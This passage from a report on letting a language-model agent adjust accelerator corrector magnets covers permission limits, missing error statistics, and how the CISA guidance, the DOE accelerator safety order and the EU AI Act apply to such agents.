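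Before the agent starts, staff should decide which results would end its permission. For the twelve correctors, these could be any write outside the permitted set, any beam dump the agent caused, or more than two bad writes in a month. Such a rule is much harder to agree on later, when people rely on the agent and can find a plausible excuse for every failure. The same records can also support a wider permission. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues hold that an agent's autonomy should match the cost, risk and reversibility of its actions, and should grow only as auditable evidence of its reliability accumulates.

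Published accounts of agents at scientific facilities contain few of the numbers needed to justify letting an assistant act. They mostly describe tasks that an agent completed and the time it saved. Some also report errors. Pandolfi and colleagues describe the wrong match for "LL Z", and Wang and colleagues list the points at which the operator had to correct the agent, but neither paper gives an error rate from long routine use. For accelerators, it is hard to find counts of how many writes an agent proposed, how many the operators refused and how many later turned out to be wrong.

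Facilities would reach 30,000 writes sooner if they pooled their counts. If the seven accelerator facilities that use Osprey each made 200 writes a week, together they would get there in about five months, instead of the nearly three years one would need alone. They would all have to use the same model and define a bad write in the same way. Each facility would still need to check its own channel names and limits.

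Existing incident systems may not collect this information. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, which runs the ALS, has a procedure for categorising and investigating events and reporting them to the DOE, according to the department's criteria. A corrector setting that wasted half an hour of study time might well fall below those criteria, and a write that the gateway blocked almost certainly would. The facility would need its own register for these cases.

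### Which rules reach a research facility

The most directly relevant official advice is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published on 3 December 2025 with other US agencies and agencies from six other countries. Operational technology means systems that control physical equipment. The document covers agents built on language models and says that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these systems. It also advises operators to limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, and to keep a way of returning to conventional automation or manual control.

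The advice is non-binding and is meant for owners and operators of critical infrastructure, such as dams and water treatment plants. Most research facilities fall outside its stated audience, although their control systems raise the same problems. The twelve-corrector permission would be compatible with the advice on safety decisions, because those decisions depend on the interlock and the limit on beam current, not on the model.

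It would be harder to follow CISA's recommendation to send data out of the control network for AI to analyse, so that the AI has no lasting access to that network. Du and colleagues recommend the opposite for beamlines, running the agent on a computer with direct access to the instrument controls. An agent that only searches archives could work from outside the network, but one that adjusts magnets needs some access, which the gateway at least limits.

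CISA also advises operators to consider whether an established tool would meet their needs before they adopt AI. Accelerators already have conventional software that corrects the beam's path. A safety case for the twelve magnets should therefore state what the agent would add, such as setting up unusual studies that nobody has programmed. Even a small risk is not justified if the agent adds nothing.

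For accelerators at DOE laboratories, there are binding requirements. DOE's *Safety of Accelerators* (2026), an order that the department approved on 5 August 2026, replaces a version from September 2022, which can remain in force through existing contracts. It exempts accelerators with an operating energy of 10 MeV or less, and simple ones whose hazards affect only the local work area. The others need four things before they operate:

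- a safety assessment that analyses the hazards and the controls against them,
- a safety envelope, approved by the department, that states the limits and essential controls for safe operation,
- a process for reviewing new activities or discoveries that may involve hazards nobody has analysed, and
- a readiness review of the equipment, people and procedures.

The order does not mention AI, but its review process applies to modifications, temporary changes and new activities that bring new or unreviewed hazards specific to accelerators. Connecting an agent could be such a change. LBNL's *Unreviewed Safety Issue Process*, written for the previous version of the order, applies this review to the laboratory's accelerators above 10 MeV. For the twelve correctors, the reviewers might reasonably conclude that the existing analysis covers anything the agent could do, since an operator can make the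 same changes. The facility should still record the reasons, because the conclusion could change if the agent were given control of more magnets or used with a stronger beam.

Passing this review would not complete the safety case. DOE's essential controls are meant to protect workers, the public and the environment, so an agent could stay within the approved envelope and still ruin a week of measurements or damage a magnet. The envelope can also include conditions on people, such as the staffing requirements for different kinds of beam operation in Jefferson Lab's *CEBAF-LERF Accelerator Safety Envelope* (2025). A laboratory with such a requirement could not count an agent as one of the operators unless DOE approved a change.

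Nuclear regulators have begun to discuss AI but have not set detailed rules for agents of this kind. In September 2024, the regulators of Britain, Canada and the United States published non-binding joint principles that base the care required on the consequences of a failure and the AI's degree of autonomy. Bye, a researcher rather than a regulator, expects the demands on nuclear plants to stay the same whatever technology they use. Whether a nuclear regulator's view matters to an accelerator depends on the country. In Canada, the nuclear regulator also licenses large accelerators, including TRIUMF's, while in the United States, DOE oversees the accelerators at its own laboratories.

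Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, override its output and stop it. The experiments on approval suggest that awareness of automation bias is the hardest of these to turn into better decisions. Bye asks when a system meets such a requirement, and whether there can be "human oversight without human insight".

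Article 14 of the EU AI Act probably does not apply to an agent that adjusts correctors at a research accelerator. The Act's high-risk categories include safety components of electricity and water supplies and of certain regulated products, but not scientific instruments in general. Article 2 also exempts AI systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. An assistant built for one beamline fits that description well. The exemption is less certain if the assistant also helps produce medical isotopes, or if it is a general coding product that a facility has connected to its controls.

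Facilities that do fall under the Act's high-risk rules now have more time to comply. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amending law has postponed these duties to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices. A hospital that adopted a laboratory's agent to adjust a treatment accelerator would have to reassess which rules apply, because the research exemption would no longer cover the agent.
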